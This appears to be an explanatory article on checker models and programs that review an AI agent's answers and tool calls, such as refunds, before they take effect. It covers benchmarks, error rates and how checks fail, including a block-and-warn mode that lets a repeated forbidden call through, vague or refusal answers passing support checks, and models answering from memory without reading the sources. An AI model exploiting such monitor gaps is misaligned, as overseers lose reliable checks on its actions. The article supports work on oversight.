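# Using a second language model to check answers and actions before they take effect

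## How a second model checks the first

Many companies now connect large language models, which are programs that generate text, to tools such as databases, search engines, and booking and payment systems. A model can then look up a customer's order and issue a refund without an employee's involvement. It can also misread the order, promise something the shop does not offer, or refund the wrong amount. One safeguard is to have a second model review the first model's answers and actions before they take effect.

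The primary model writes the answer or plans the action. The checker model, which some authors call an evaluator, verifier, reviewer, judge or critic, reviews the result in a separate call. The controller, which is ordinary program code, passes material between the two and acts on the checker's verdict. The checker can be the same model as the primary with different instructions, or a different model. The choice matters because two models can make correlated errors, meaning they make mistakes on the same items more often than they would by chance.

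### A refund, step by step

Suppose a customer of an online shop wants to return a water bottle for a refund of $54.04. The bottle and its price come from a test task in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). The primary model first calls a lookup tool, which only reads from the database. The tool result shows the item, its price, the status "delivered" and the credit card that paid for it. The model then writes a draft, which is a reply that has not yet gone to the customer. It also plans a state-changing call, which is a call that alters something in the world. In this case, the call would send $54.04 back to the card.

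A checker can run before a reply is sent, before an action such as a refund is carried out, or at both points. A wrong sentence can be corrected in the next message, but money sent to the wrong account may not come back. Some designs check later, after the tool has run. *Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives* (Jin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a verifier examines each tool result and can send the planning model back to work up to three times. Checking at that stage is early enough for a lookup but too late to prevent a mistaken refund.

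Whatever its position, the checker settles up to three questions. The relevance check determines whether the draft answers what the user asked. If the customer also wanted to know when the money would arrive, and the draft only confirms the return, the draft fails. This check uses only the customer's messages and the draft, so it cannot catch a false statement.

The support check, which many authors call groundedness or faithfulness, tests whether the draft's claims follow from the tool results or source texts. A draft that gives a price of $64.04 when the lookup returned $54.04 fails, but the checker can catch the error only if its input includes the tool results. If the database itself holds the wrong price, a draft that repeats it passes, because the check doesn't test whether the source is correct.

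The policy check tests whether the action follows the operator's written rules and the user's instructions. For example, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) includes a retail rulebook for a simulated shop. Under its rules, the agent must establish who the customer is, even if the customer supplies a user ID. Only delivered orders can be returned. Refunds may go only to the original payment method or to a gift card the customer already has. Before making any change, the agent must list the details and get an explicit "yes". A checker applying these rules needs the rulebook, the order record and the conversation, which is the only place the "yes" appears.

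The shop's own software often allows a forbidden refund. Barres and colleagues warn the agent in the same test's airline rulebook that the cancellation tool does not enforce the cancellation rules. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested GPT-4o mini, a cheap model, as the airline agent in *Reason Less, Verify More*. In 78% of its failures, the database ended up wrong even though no tool had returned an error.

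They used four short programs, which they call gates, rather than a second model. The gates compare each planned change with the database and reject it if it breaks a rule. The success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs. When a rule depends only on database fields, a program can check it with very little computation. It is harder to write a program that decides whether a customer's "sure, whatever" counts as explicit consent, and a checker model is more useful there.

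### What can follow a failed check

Suppose the checker finds that the refund is headed for a card that is not on the customer's account. The designer can choose among these responses:

- Flag the call. It goes ahead with a warning attached, and staff can look at it later.
- Return the work for revision. The primary model gets its draft or plan back with the checker's objection and tries again.
- Block with a reason. The refund does not run, and the primary model receives an explanation where it would have received the tool result.
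- Block without a reason. The refund does not run, and the primary model has to guess what to change.
- Ask a person, either the customer or an employee, whether to proceed.
- End the run.

*AgentSpec* (2025) is a language for writing rules that constrain agents while they run. Its rules can trigger four responses: stopping, asking the user, having the model plan a correction, or carrying out a predefined action. In the refund case, the predefined action might be to open a ticket for the billing team.

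Real systems combine these responses, and their labels can be misleading. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) tests a mode called block-and-warn, in which the controller stops a forbidden tool call once but lets it through if the model repeats it unchanged, which is more like a delayed flag. In the paper's other mode, soft-block, repeated violations of the same rule end the run. Anyone comparing "blocking" systems therefore has to find out what happens on the second attempt. The responses also differ in how much harm they do when the checker is wrong.

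Reddy and colleagues let a call proceed if the check itself crashes, so that a bug in the check cannot stop legitimate work. A business that moves large sums might reasonably block the call instead.

### Checking before the act and grading after it

Developers also use models to grade finished runs, which looks similar to checking answers and actions before they take effect. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* includes a sample grading scheme for a refund case, with support and policy checks on whether the agent verified the customer's identity, kept the refund to $100 or less, and based its reply on the policy it had looked up. But the grader reads the transcript (the complete record of the run) and can also inspect the outcome (the final state of the database), so the refund has already gone out by the time it is checked. *VIGIL* (2026), another system for enforcing rules on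 running agents, starts from the limitation that model judges reading whole runs work offline and cannot stop a pending call.

A checker that must act before a call takes effect has less information than one that grades a finished run. Elkoussy and Perez write their rules in temporal logic, and their software can test each planned call against everything that has happened so far. This works well for a rule such as "look up the order before refunding it", since a premature refund is a definite violation. But they leave rules such as "send a confirmation after every refund" to grading afterwards, because the confirmation may still come at any point until the run ends. A model's error rate on finished transcripts may therefore be a poor guide to its performance halfway through a run.

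### From feedback loop to binding verdict

In December 2024, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described a simple version called the evaluator-optimizer workflow in *Building effective agents*. One model call generates a response, another evaluates it and gives feedback, and the two repeat in a loop. Anthropic recommended it for tasks where the criteria are clear and revision measurably helps, such as literary translation and complex searches. According to the guide, using one model instance to answer users and another to screen their requests also tends to work better than having a single call do both. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* later listed evaluator-optimizer among the three patterns the company most often sees in production.

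Anthropic's *Evaluator optimizer* (2024) includes sample code in which a generator writes a solution and an evaluator returns PASS, NEEDS_IMPROVEMENT or FAIL, with comments. Unless the verdict is PASS, the generator receives its earlier attempts and the latest comments and writes again. In the printed example, the task is to implement a small data structure. The evaluator judges the core algorithm correct but sends the solution back for missing error handling, type hints and documentation, none of which the task had asked for. The code sets no limit on the number of rounds, and the evaluator's instructions permit a PASS only when it has no further suggestions, so the loop could run for a long time if the evaluator keeps finding small things to improve.

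Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, propose a stricter definition. They start from ReAct, a common agent design in which a model alternates between writing a thought and calling a tool, and decides for itself when it has finished. For a check on such an agent to count as verification, they set four conditions:

1. The verdict comes from a component other than the one that produced the work.
2. The controller enforces the verdict, so the producer cannot treat it as advice.
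3. Each verifier inspects one level of the task (a single step, the plan or the final answer), so that a rejection locates the fault.
4. Retries are limited, and when they run out the system declines to answer and names the level that failed.

A system that only flags problems fails the second condition, so it does not count as verification under this definition. Anthropic's sample loop fails the fourth because it does not limit retries. The pilot study shows why a limit matters. A model reviewing plans rejected all five it saw, typically on the grounds that nothing in the plan ensured that two things the plan treated as identical really were. No search plan could meet that objection, because a plan cannot guarantee what the search will return. Since retries were limited, the system stopped planning and tried to answer the question directly.

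The pilot is weak evidence that verification improves agents. It consists of 47 runs on five questions with one small model. Without checks, the agent tried each question twice and answered none of them. With program checks and no planning stage, it answered in eight of ten attempts and declined in the other two. But the checked versions also had loop controls, including one that refused to repeat an identical tool call, and Afoud and Wu concede that they cannot separate the effect of the checks from that of the controls. Program checks accounted for eight of the nine corrections and model judges for one. The judges were the same model as the agent they judged, and Afoud and Wu admit that this formally meets their first condition but does not serve its purpose.

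### Measuring a checker's errors

A checker can accept a bad output or action, or reject a good one. The miss rate is the share of bad ones it accepts, and recall is the share it catches, so the two add up to 100%. The false-alarm rate is the share of good ones it rejects. Precision is the share of its rejections that are correct.

Take 1,000 drafts, 50 of them bad, and a checker with 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate.

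| | Rejected | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad drafts | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Good drafts | about 48 | about 902 | 950 |
| All drafts | about 88 | about 912 | 1,000 |

The checker catches 40 bad drafts and rejects about 48 good ones. Its precision is about 46%: fewer than half its rejections are right, although both of its error rates look respectable. The cause is the base rate, the share of drafts that are bad to begin with. Five percent of a large pile of good drafts outweighs 80% of a small pile of bad ones. In general, with base rate *b*, recall *r* and false-alarm rate *f*,

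precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

If 200 of the 1,000 drafts were bad, the same checker would have a precision of 80%. With only 10 bad drafts, its precision would be about 14%. So as primary models improve, a larger share of an unchanged checker's alarms will be false. Raising precision to 90% in the original example, with recall unchanged, would require a false-alarm rate below half a percent.

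The checker still cuts the share of bad drafts among those that pass from 5% to about 1.1%. Whether that justifies 48 needless rejections depends on what happens after a rejection. A single accuracy figure doesn't show this tradeoff. The checker gives the right verdict on about 94% of drafts, while approving every draft would be right 95% of the time.

False alarms also accumulate over a long task. If an agent makes ten legitimate tool calls and each has an independent 5% risk of rejection, the chance of at least one wrongful rejection is about 40%. A program used in place of the model can also reject legitimate calls. Of the four gates that Reddy and colleagues wrote, one was right in all 161 of its rejections, while another was right in only 5% of its rejections.

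### τ²-bench and Pass^4

Several experiments on checkers use τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents that Barres and colleagues developed at Sierra, a company that builds such agents. One language model plays the customer, following a script that the agent cannot see. The agent has a written company policy, tools that read the company's database and tools that change it. The test has 115 tasks in an online shop, 50 at an airline and 114 at a telephone company. In the telephone tasks, the simulated customer also has tools, for instance to switch off airplane mode. Success depends mainly on whether the final database matches the correct one, or whether the phone works again. In some tasks the agent must also give the customer particular information.

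Scoring by final state is quick and objective, but it misses some violations. Yao and colleagues, who built the original τ-bench, note that an agent can break the policy by filing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation and still score a success. A checker that rightly blocks such a return therefore doesn't improve the agent's score.

The simulated customers make mistakes too. Barres and colleagues had people review 100 airline conversations, and the reviewers found errors by the customer model in 47. In 13 of those conversations, the errors were serious enough to prevent success. Some answer keys were also wrong. A benchmark page at Princeton, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, lists known problems in 24 of the original 50 airline tasks, and Sierra's *τ³-Bench* includes corrections to all three domains. Scores from different versions are not strictly comparable, and a gain of a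 few points on 50 airline tasks may not reflect a real improvement.

Results are usually reported as Pass^1, the average success rate on a single attempt, and Pass^4, the share of tasks that the agent completes in all four trials. Yao and colleagues introduced the general measure, Pass^k, because a company serving thousands of customers needs an agent that handles the same request correctly every time. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* trials of a task, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose *k* of the *c* successes, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* of the *n* trials. The score is the average over tasks. With four trials, a task's Pass^4 estimate is one if every trial succeeded and zero otherwise.

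Two agents with the same Pass^1 can differ widely on Pass^4. An agent that always solves the same half of the tasks and always fails the rest scores 50% on both. An agent with a 50% chance of solving each task on every attempt also has a Pass^1 of 50%, but its expected Pass^4 is about 6%.

Sierra reports that by 2026 leading models routinely exceeded 80% Pass^1 on the shop, airline and telephone tasks. A newer set of banking tasks, where the agent must find the relevant rules among hundreds of documents, was much harder. In March 2026 the best model, GPT-5.2, reached 25.5% Pass^1 and 9.3% Pass^4. If every task had the same 25.5% chance of success, the model would have succeeded four times out of four on fewer than one task in 200. It evidently solved a small group of tasks dependably and failed most of the others.

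## Ready-made checks for relevance and support

Programming frameworks, cloud providers and monitoring companies all offer relevance and support checks, so developers don't have to write their own. The products differ in what they pass to the checker model, and this determines which errors it can find.

### Two evaluators and a retry loop in Spring AI

Spring AI is an open-source framework for adding language models to Java applications. Spring's *Evaluation Testing* describes two evaluators that take the same three inputs: the user's question, the material the application retrieved to answer it, and the model's response.

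RelevancyEvaluator puts the question, the retrieved material and the draft answer into a prompt, and the checker model answers YES or NO. Despite the name, under the default prompt the model judges whether the draft is in line with the retrieved material, which is closer to a support check. A draft that repeats the material accurately without answering the question might well get a YES. Developers who want a stricter relevance check can replace the prompt.

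FactCheckingEvaluator's prompt contains a document and a claim but not the question, and the evaluator returns true if the document supports the claim. Meléndez and Pollack, in *Class FactCheckingEvaluator*, warn against using it to test a model's knowledge without reference material. To save money, Spring suggests using MiniCheck, a small fact-checking model from Bespoke Labs. But according to Ollama's page for MiniCheck, users should first split a multi-sentence claim into sentences. FactCheckingEvaluator treats the entire response as one claim, so developers have to add that step to check long answers with MiniCheck.

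Spring's examples run both evaluators in software tests, and neither sends a failed draft back. *LLM Response Evaluation with Spring AI* (Tzolov, 2025) provides a separate retry loop for live use. A checker model rates how well the answer addresses the question on a scale from 1 to 4. If the rating is too low, the loop adds the checker's feedback to the user's message and calls the primary model again. The demonstration requires a 4 and allows 15 retries. If the last retry fails, the loop logs a warning and returns the last draft anyway, whereas under Afoud and Wu's definition of verification the system would decline to answer.

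In the demonstration, a user asks about the weather in Paris, and the weather tool randomly returns 15°C or one of two absurd temperatures. The checker rejects a draft that reports −255°C as physically impossible. That temperature is in fact possible, since absolute zero is about −273°C, but it could not occur in Paris. On the next attempt, the tool returns 15°C and the draft passes.

The checker receives the question and the answer but never the tool result, so it can reject a figure only if the figure looks implausible. Each retry can also run the tools again, which is harmless for a weather lookup but could pay a customer twice if the tool issues refunds. Tzolov warns developers to take particular care with components that maintain external state.

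### Thresholds, rewrites and cancelled calls

Amazon's model-hosting service, Bedrock, gives each response one score for relevance and another for grounding, its name for support. According to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, the developer sets a minimum between 0 and 0.99 for each score. If a response falls below either minimum, Bedrock can replace it with a prewritten message or let it through and report the detection. A higher minimum stops more bad answers but also more good ones. In the default "Classic" tier, anything the source does not state lowers the grounding score, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing. The newer "Standard" tier tolerates both. Since the same response can get different scores in the two tiers, AWS advises customers to retest their minimums before switching.

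Bedrock processes a response in chunks and counts the whole response as relevant if any one chunk is. A long response can therefore contain irrelevant chunks and still pass. If the application streams responses, the user may read an entire irrelevant response before the check finishes.

Cleanlab, a company that sells error detection for AI systems, offers a single trustworthiness score. In Cleanlab's *Improving LangGraph prebuilt Agents via Trustworthiness Scoring*, the scorer receives the conversation, the tool results and descriptions of the available tools. It scores every output of the primary model, including planned tool calls. If the score is below 0.8, the controller cancels any planned calls and sends the primary model an explanation and a request to rewrite its output. The score depends partly on consistency. In one of the printed explanations, the objection is that the model might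 also have given a different answer.

This score estimates whether a response is correct, not whether the tool results support it. In one example, a dummy tool reports that the chipmaker AMD had revenues of $100 in 2022. The first draft repeats the figure and would pass a support check, but Cleanlab's scorer rejects it because AMD's revenues are in the billions. The second draft gives the figure and warns that it looks unusually low. The scorer rejects this too, because it cannot verify the answer. The third draft asks the user for more specific details and passes. The user never sees the warning, which was probably the most useful thing the agent had produced.

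The right cutoff also varies. In another tutorial, Cleanlab scores the answers of an airline's support agent. A broken tool returns a reference to an insurance policy instead of its terms, and the agent invents the coverage. That answer scores 0.81, just above the first tutorial's cutoff. A correct answer about refunds scores 0.98, and an invented discount plan scores 0.43. The airline tutorial uses a cutoff of 0.9, which separates the correct answer from the two invented ones. But these are a few chosen examples, so they don't establish an error rate.

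Phoenix, a program for recording and evaluating AI applications, has a check for how an agent uses tool results. According to its maker, Arize, the checker receives the user's request, the tool call, the tool result and the agent's output. It fails an agent that invents data, reverses the meaning of a result, converts a date incorrectly, leaks a password from the tool result or gives up after a temporary error. Arize's instructions describe using the check on recorded runs and experiments, where it helps developers find faults afterwards.

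### One verdict or many

A support check can judge the answer as a whole, or it can split the answer into claims, test each against the evidence, and reject the answer if any claim fails.

AWS's documentation includes a list of bank fees that makes a convenient example. Opening a checking account is free, and maintaining it costs $10 a month. Domestic transfers are free, while international transfers carry a 1% charge. Suppose a customer asks what the account costs, and the primary model drafts this reply:

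> Opening a checking account is free, and the account costs $10 a month. Domestic transfers are free. International transfers cost $10 each.

The draft makes four claims, and the source supports the first three. The fourth is wrong because a customer who sends $5,000 abroad will pay $50. A checker that judges the whole reply is given text that is mostly right and includes a figure, $10, that appears in the source. A program that only searched for that figure would find it and pass the draft. A checker that tests the fourth claim separately has to compare it with the 1% charge.

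Errors like this get past real checkers. *Just Ask Jev* (2026), which tests a model built to return probabilities, describes a response that added "which killed 224 people" to its account of an event. The source didn't give a death toll, and the model judge missed the addition.

Splitting also allows a more precise repair. The validator in Guardrails AI's *bespoke minicheck* can test each sentence separately and return only the supported claims. In the bank example, the customer would get an accurate reply that left out international transfers, which would be a poor result if they had asked about sending money abroad.

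Claims can lose their meaning when a program extracts them from the text. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, had a model read statements from 14 fact-checking benchmarks without their source documents. They discarded about 42% as ambiguous or unverifiable, such as "This is not considered overpopulation", where nothing shows what "this" is. A claim-by-claim checker has to rewrite such sentences to stand alone, and the rewriting can introduce errors.

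False alarms accumulate across the claims in a draft, just as they do across an agent's tool calls. Some claims can also be verified only by combining several lines of the source. Seo and colleagues found that MiniCheck did notably worse than the best large model on tests that require this kind of reasoning.

### How often support checks err

*FACTS Grounding* is a Google benchmark for long answers based on documents of up to 32,000 tokens (short pieces of text). A judge model reads the whole answer and must reject it if even one claim lacks support. To choose the judges, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) compared several models with human ratings of 320 answers. The published percentages imply that people considered 252 of the answers grounded and 68 ungrounded, and they yield these counts:

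| Judge | Ungrounded answers accepted (of 68) | Grounded answers rejected (of 252) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, original prompt | 58 | 3 | 81% |
| GPT-5, original prompt | 49 | 18 | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, revised prompt | 35 | 42 | 76% |
| GPT-5, revised prompt | 22 | 69 | 72% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest accuracy but accepted 85% of the ungrounded answers. Accepting every answer would have given 79% accuracy. The benchmark uses GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with the revised prompt, which did better on a measure that gives grounded and ungrounded answers equal weight. Even so, GPT-5 missed about a third of the ungrounded answers, and only 40% of the answers it rejected were ungrounded.

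The small difference between the two prompts cut GPT-5's misses by more than half but nearly quadrupled its false alarms. A developer who rewords a checker's instructions therefore needs to measure both error rates again.

An answer can pass a grounding check by being vague. One sample response in *The FACTS Leaderboard* attributes a fall in revenue to unspecified "challenges", although the user asked for the reasons. The same judges separately check whether an answer addresses the request, and the benchmark counts it as accurate only if it passes both checks.

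LLM-AggreFact is a larger benchmark, and most of its claims are shorter. It combines 11 datasets in which people labelled whether a document supports a claim. Its ranking uses balanced accuracy, which is 100% minus the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, so guessing scores 50%. *HalluGuard* (October 2025) reported 77.6% for Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model with downloadable weights. In November 2026, the best published result was 79.5%, only about two points higher.

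Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report the most detailed error rates in *GauntletScore*, from running their system on all 29,320 claims in the test set. They founded the company that sells GauntletScore, so their comparison is not independent, but they released the system's verdict on every claim. The system splits each claim into parts and asks models from different providers, called readers, about those parts. Readers A and B are fast models that return probabilities. Reader C, a slower general-purpose model, is also used unless A and B are both confident that the source supports the claim. Evidence against a claim counts only if two readers agree on it.

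Hobbs and Hinson also tested each reader alone, with one question about the whole claim. On a sample of 2,992 claims, the average error rates across the 11 datasets were:

| Checker | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reader A alone | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| Reader B alone | 33.4% | 11.0% |
| Reader C alone | 20.5% | 20.3% |
| GauntletScore | 22.5% | 17.5% |

GauntletScore, which splits claims and combines three models, had a balanced accuracy 0.37 points higher than Reader C, a single strong model that reads each claim whole. The difference is within the margin of error.

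Splitting seems to matter more for long texts. The AggreFact-CNN dataset pairs news articles with summaries of several sentences. GauntletScore caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries, while Reader A caught 21. GauntletScore was right about 15 summaries that Reader A got wrong, in eight cases because it read one sentence at a time and found a single wrong detail. On claims from Wikipedia, GauntletScore was too strict, keeping 71% of the supported claims while Reader A kept 88%. It often rejected claims that were fair paraphrases or had trivial omissions. AI agents, rather than people, sorted these errors into types.

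When most claims are supported, GauntletScore's extra strictness can lead to many more wrong rejections. In RAGTruth, the largest of the 11 datasets, fewer than 8% of the 16,371 claims lack support. GauntletScore caught about 150 more unsupported claims there than Reader A did, but wrongly rejected nearly 1,200 more supported ones. About a third of its rejections were correct, compared with almost half of Reader A's.

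A simple program inside GauntletScore compares the numbers in a claim with those in the source. Across the whole benchmark, it rejected 107 supported claims and caught 29 unsupported ones. A claim can be supported even if its numbers don't exactly match the source, for example when it rounds 1,000.3 to 1,000.

Some of the measured errors are mistakes in the human labels. Seo and colleagues assembled 1,749 claims, mostly from LLM-AggreFact, and ran four models on them. People then reviewed the 344 claims where a model disagreed with the label and three model judges approved its reasoning. They found that 117 had the wrong label and 159 were ambiguous. The model was clearly at fault in only 68.

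Every checker scored higher after Seo and colleagues corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous claims. On macro F1, which gives supported and unsupported claims equal weight, Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 76.0 to 86.0. MiniCheck rose from 73.4 to 81.2 but fell from second place to fifth. The procedure favours models somewhat, because nobody reviewed the claims on which all four models agreed with a wrong label. The results still cast doubt on small differences near the top of the ranking.

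It also weakens GauntletScore's best result. Seo and colleagues' sample from AggreFact-CNN contained 47 unsupported claims before the cleaning and 21 after it, so some of the 57 summaries labelled unsupported in Hobbs and Hinson's test may be accurate.

Seo and colleagues also found that adding nine worked examples to the prompt raised the scores of 11 of the 12 general-purpose models they tested.

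### Checkers that search or run code

The checkers described so far judge a draft using only the text they receive. If that text leaves out the evidence, a model judge has to rely on what it learned in training. Some researchers have given judges tools to search for evidence.

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested whether external tools help a language model judge pick the better of two responses. Guessing would be right half the time. Their system first decides which tools suit the responses. It can search the web for evidence on individual facts, run code, or use code to check arithmetic. A model then makes the final choice using the tool results. If no tool seems useful, the system falls back on an ordinary judge.

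One test used pairs of long answers, with factual errors planted in one of each pair. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o chose the better answer 63% of the time, and adding the tools raised this to 81%. A more elaborate prompt, which had the judge write its own answer first, reached 78% without tools and 80% with them. Better instructions alone therefore produced most of the improvement that the search tool did. Human annotators, when they expressed a preference, were right about 77% of the time.

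Running code made a larger difference on 310 difficult programming problems. The judge with the elaborate prompt chose the correct solution 38% of the time without tools and 72% with them. Without tools, it did worse than chance because the judges tended to prefer the faulty solutions, all of which GPT-4 had written.

The tools were less useful elsewhere. On 116 arithmetic word problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, judges with tools were right only about 56% of the time, and the judge with the elaborate prompt did better without tools. On simple programming tasks, GPT-4-style judges were right more than 97% of the time without tools, and adding them reduced accuracy by up to 9%. Findeis and colleagues suspect that running the code introduced errors into judgements that were already good. In nine of the 30 mistakes they examined, the system had chosen the wrong tool, and in 18 the judge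 was wrong with or without tools.

*TALE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2025) describes a judge that decides whether a single answer is correct, which is closer to checking an answer before it is sent. The judge first searches the web using only the question, so that a wrong answer does not steer the search. It then summarises the top three results and considers whether they are enough to judge the answer. After two more rounds with refined searches, it gives a verdict.

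The evaluation used 300 questions from each of several datasets, and three people judged the answers for two of the datasets. Cohen's kappa measured agreement with the human majority, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. When GPT-4o mini judged its own answers, search raised kappa from 0.38 to 0.91 on ambiguous questions and from 0.38 to 0.70 on questions that require facts from several sources. Agreement improved in all 18 combinations of answering model, judge and dataset.

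Without search, the judges approved too many answers. GPT-3.5 accepted 81% of its own answers to the ambiguous questions, but only 64% when it could search. In one case, a model named the wrong singer for a television theme song. Judges without tools accepted the answer, but the search found the right name.

Agreement with the human judges fell in a fourth round of searching, probably because redundant and irrelevant material was piling up. Badshah and colleagues examined 100 disagreements between the model judge and the human judges. They found searches based on a misreading of the question, conflicting sources, and correct evidence that the model judge had misinterpreted.

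An evaluation costs about a fifth of a cent but takes 27 seconds, a long time for a customer to wait in a chat. The checker also cannot use web search to find out what a customer paid for a water bottle. It would need its own access to the shop's database to check that independently.

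## An experiment on whether tool results support the answer

In most of the tests described so far, the checker receives a source text and a claim. An agent has to find its own sources, and it may answer without opening them. Elkoussy and Perez measured how often models do this when answering questions about computer code.

The researchers chose 16 open-source Python projects, some well known, such as Flask and Pandas, and others with few users. For each project, they had Claude Opus 4.7 write ten questions about which file defines a particular function or class. Three models answered the questions: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-397B (the number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters). The models had one tool for listing a folder's contents and another for reading a file. Each model answered every question twice under each of two prompts, which produced 1,917 valid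 runs.

The default prompt told the model to read the source code and not to rely on memory. The strict prompt allowed it to mention only names and paths it had seen in files it had opened. If the model couldn't find the answer, the strict prompt told it to say so in a fixed sentence, and added that refusing this way was better than answering without evidence.

### A rule that matches names

The support check is a program, not a language model. Its fixed rule is that every name, file path and number in the answer must appear in some tool result, but the working version is narrower. It extracts file paths, function signatures and other identifiers from the answer, ignores about 60 common terms, and looks for the rest in the text that the file-reading tool returned. A path that the model saw only in a folder listing doesn't count, because a listing doesn't show what a file contains.

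A separate test compares the answer with an answer key. The two tests together give four possible outcomes:

- Correct and supported. Qwen3.5-9B had to find the function `request` in the Requests library. It opened `src/requests/api.py` and named that file.
- Correct but unsupported. The model names the right file, but the answer contains at least one name or path that it never saw in an opened file.
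- Incorrect but supported. The model opens a file and names it, but the function is defined elsewhere.
- Incorrect and unsupported. Asked about a function in the plotting library Matplotlib, Qwen3.5-9B listed three folders, opened nothing and guessed the wrong file.

The results, as percentages of each model's answers, were:

| Model and prompt | Correct, supported | Correct, unsupported | Incorrect, supported | Incorrect, unsupported |
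|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, default | 3.4 | 7.5 | 48.4 | 40.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, strict | 4.1 | 3.8 | 50.6 | 41.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B, default | 0.0 | 48.8 | 1.6 | 49.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B, strict | 3.4 | 44.7 | 9.7 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, default | 0.0 | 49.7 | 0.0 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, strict | 0.3 | 59.4 | 3.4 | 36.9 |

Under the default prompt, about half of the two larger models' answers were correct, but none of the correct answers were supported by tool results. About half of the smallest model's answers passed the rule, but nearly all of those were wrong.

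Under the default prompt, blocking answers with this rule would have stopped about 97% of the correct answers across the three models and let through about 26% of the incorrect ones. An answer that passed was less likely to be correct than one that failed, even for Qwen3.5-9B alone.

Elkoussy and Perez suspect that the models were answering from memory. As evidence, they say that accuracy under the default prompt fell from 52% to 24% as the projects became less popular. But their detailed results show the opposite, with 52% accuracy on the least popular projects and 24% on the most popular. The number of runs in each group also doesn't match their list of projects, so we can't tell from the popularity figures whether the models were answering from memory.

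Some of the answers classed as unsupported probably did rest on evidence. An answer fails the rule if even one name in it is missing from the files, and long answers contain many names. In one run, Qwen3.5-397B read four files and wrote an answer with 76 names and paths. The program found only 53 of them in the files, so the answer failed. (The answer was also scored as wrong, although the model had found a base class with the right name. The answer key listed only one of several definitions.) With the strict prompt, the same model opened about seven more files per question and its accuracy rose by ten percentage points, but only one of its correct answers passed the rule.

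### 77.6% agreement and a kappa of 0.09

Elkoussy and Perez also gave the finished runs to a checker model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It received the question, the answer and the whole trace (the record of tool calls and results), and decided whether the trace supported every factual claim in the answer. It judged each run five times, and the majority verdict counted.

The judge and the rule agreed on 77.6% of the runs, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.09, close to chance level. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*꜀ is the agreement expected by chance, then

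κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*꜀) / (1 − *p*꜀).

The agreement expected by chance depends on how often each checker gives each verdict. The rule passed 20.9% of the answers and the judge passed 6.4%. If both had given verdicts at random at those rates, they would have both passed 1.3% of the answers (0.209 × 0.064) and both failed 74.0% (0.791 × 0.936), agreeing on about 75.4%. The observed agreement was only 2.2 points higher, out of a possible 24.6, a ratio of 0.09.

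The published totals also determine how the verdicts overlapped:

| | Judge: supported | Judge: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: supported | about 2.5% | about 18.4% | 20.9% |
| Rule: unsupported | about 3.9% | about 75.2% | 79.1% |
| Total | 6.4% | 93.6% | 100% |

In nearly all the cases where the rule and the judge agreed, both rejected the answer. The judge accepted about one in eight of the answers that passed the rule.

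A low kappa can make two checkers look worse than they are. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, describe two vets who examined the left eyes of 60 dogs to decide which were fit for breeding. The vets agreed on 53 of them, or 88%, but kappa was 0.18 because they approved almost every dog. In a simulated version with the same seven disagreements but roughly equal numbers of approvals and rejections, kappa was 0.77. Kowalska and colleagues advise also reporting agreement on each verdict separately. For a given verdict, this is twice the number of cases where both checkers gave it, divided by the number of times the first gave it plus the number of times the second did. In the code experiment, this agreement is about 87% for "unsupported" and 18% for "supported".

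The results for individual models confirm that the rule and the judge did disagree. Under the default prompt, they agreed on more than 97% of the larger models' answers because both rejected nearly all of them. On Qwen3.5-9B, where the rule passed about half the answers, they agreed 54% of the time under the default prompt and 48% under the strict one.

Elkoussy and Perez attribute much of this to a weakness in the rule. Qwen3.5-9B often opened a file and then named it in its answer, although the function was somewhere else. The path appears in both the answer and the trace, so the answer passes, but nothing in the trace shows that the file defines the function. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) gives a similar example from banking. An answer can contain the right account value and the right limit and still be wrong about which is higher.

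It is less clear that the judge was better at checking support. Elkoussy and Perez think it also used its own knowledge of popular libraries, in which case it was partly judging whether the answer was correct. In their totals, well over half the answers the judge accepted had failed the rule, which doesn't fit their conclusion that the judge treated passing the rule as necessary but not sufficient. The judge may have accepted paths from folder listings, which the rule ignores. Nobody labelled the runs by hand for support, so we can't tell from the experiment which checker was right more often.

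A version of the judge that received only the question and the answer did no better than calling every answer wrong would have. Under the default prompt, its verdicts matched the answer key 62.8% of the time, compared with about 63.5% for that baseline.

### Why refusals pass

The rule requires every function name or path in the answer to appear in a file. A refusal such as "I don't know – not found in the source I read" contains neither, so it passes automatically.

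Refusals account for most of the apparent benefit of the strict prompt for the larger models. The published percentages imply that Qwen3.5-397B went from no supported answers to 12, of which 11 were refusals, and that Gemma-4-31B went from five to 42, of which 30 were refusals. Gemma-4-31B's answers that were both correct and supported rose from none to 11, a much smaller improvement than the support score alone would suggest.

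A model judge can have the same gap if its instructions define support in this way. Under the judge's instructions in *ParaAgent* (2026), refusals and omissions don't lower the faithfulness score, and an answer that makes no claim based on the tools passes. A separate quality verdict, based on whether the answer delivers what the user requested, acts as a relevance check. An honest report that a tool failed can pass the faithfulness check, but it doesn't count as completing the task.

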